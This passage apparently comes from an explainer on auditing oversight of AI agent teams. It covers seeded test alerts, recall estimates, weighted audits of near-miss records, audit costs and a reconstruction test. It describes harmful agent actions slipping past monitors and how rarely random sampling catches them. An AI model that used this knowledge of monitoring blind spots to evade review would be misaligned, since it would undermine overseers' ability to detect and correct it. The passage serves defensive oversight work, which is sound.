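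Twenty seeded alerts a day would take the ten reviewers in the example about three hours and twenty minutes, or 4% of their time. If reviewers caught 90 of the 100 alerts seeded over five days, their true recall on such cases would probably be between about 83% and 94%. The company has to reveal each test before anyone stops a real team because of it. The main limitation is that somebody had to think of every seeded case, so a high score is only weak evidence that reviewers would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour.

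Audits of unflagged records can find the unfamiliar kind, but harm is too rare for sampling single actions at random to work. In the example, six harmful actions a day get past the monitors, so reviewers who spent all their time checking random actions, 480 a day, would expect to find one about every 29 years. Sampling an agent's whole record for the day works better. If the six actions belong to six different agents, each randomly chosen record has a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing one.

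The company can improve its odds by auditing near misses more heavily, meaning records that scored just below the alarm threshold. It then weights each band of scores by its size:

estimated misses in a band = misses found × records in the band ÷ records audited.

Suppose the company audits 100 of the 300 near misses and 100 of the roughly 29,200 other unflagged records each day. After a month, it has found 30 misses among the near misses, or one a day, which implies three a day among all 300. It has found none among 3,000 of the other records. The best estimate is then three misses a day against 24 catches, a recall of 89%, while the true recall in this example is 80%. But finding no misses in 3,000 records is also compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, or about 29 more misses a day, which would put recall at 43%.

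These audits are also expensive, because a record of 1,000 actions takes far longer than ten minutes to read. The Hugging Face investigators used about $300 in computing credits per transcript. At that rate, auditing 200 records a day would cost $60,000 a day. A routine audit should be much cheaper, but if a model does most of the reading, the company again needs to know what that model misses.

Reid and colleagues propose one more test that doesn't depend on finding misbehaviour. The company samples finished jobs and asks reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. It records how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss. If reviewers can't explain an agent team's work with a whole afternoon to study it, the company shouldn't count on them to explain it within 30 minutes of an alert.
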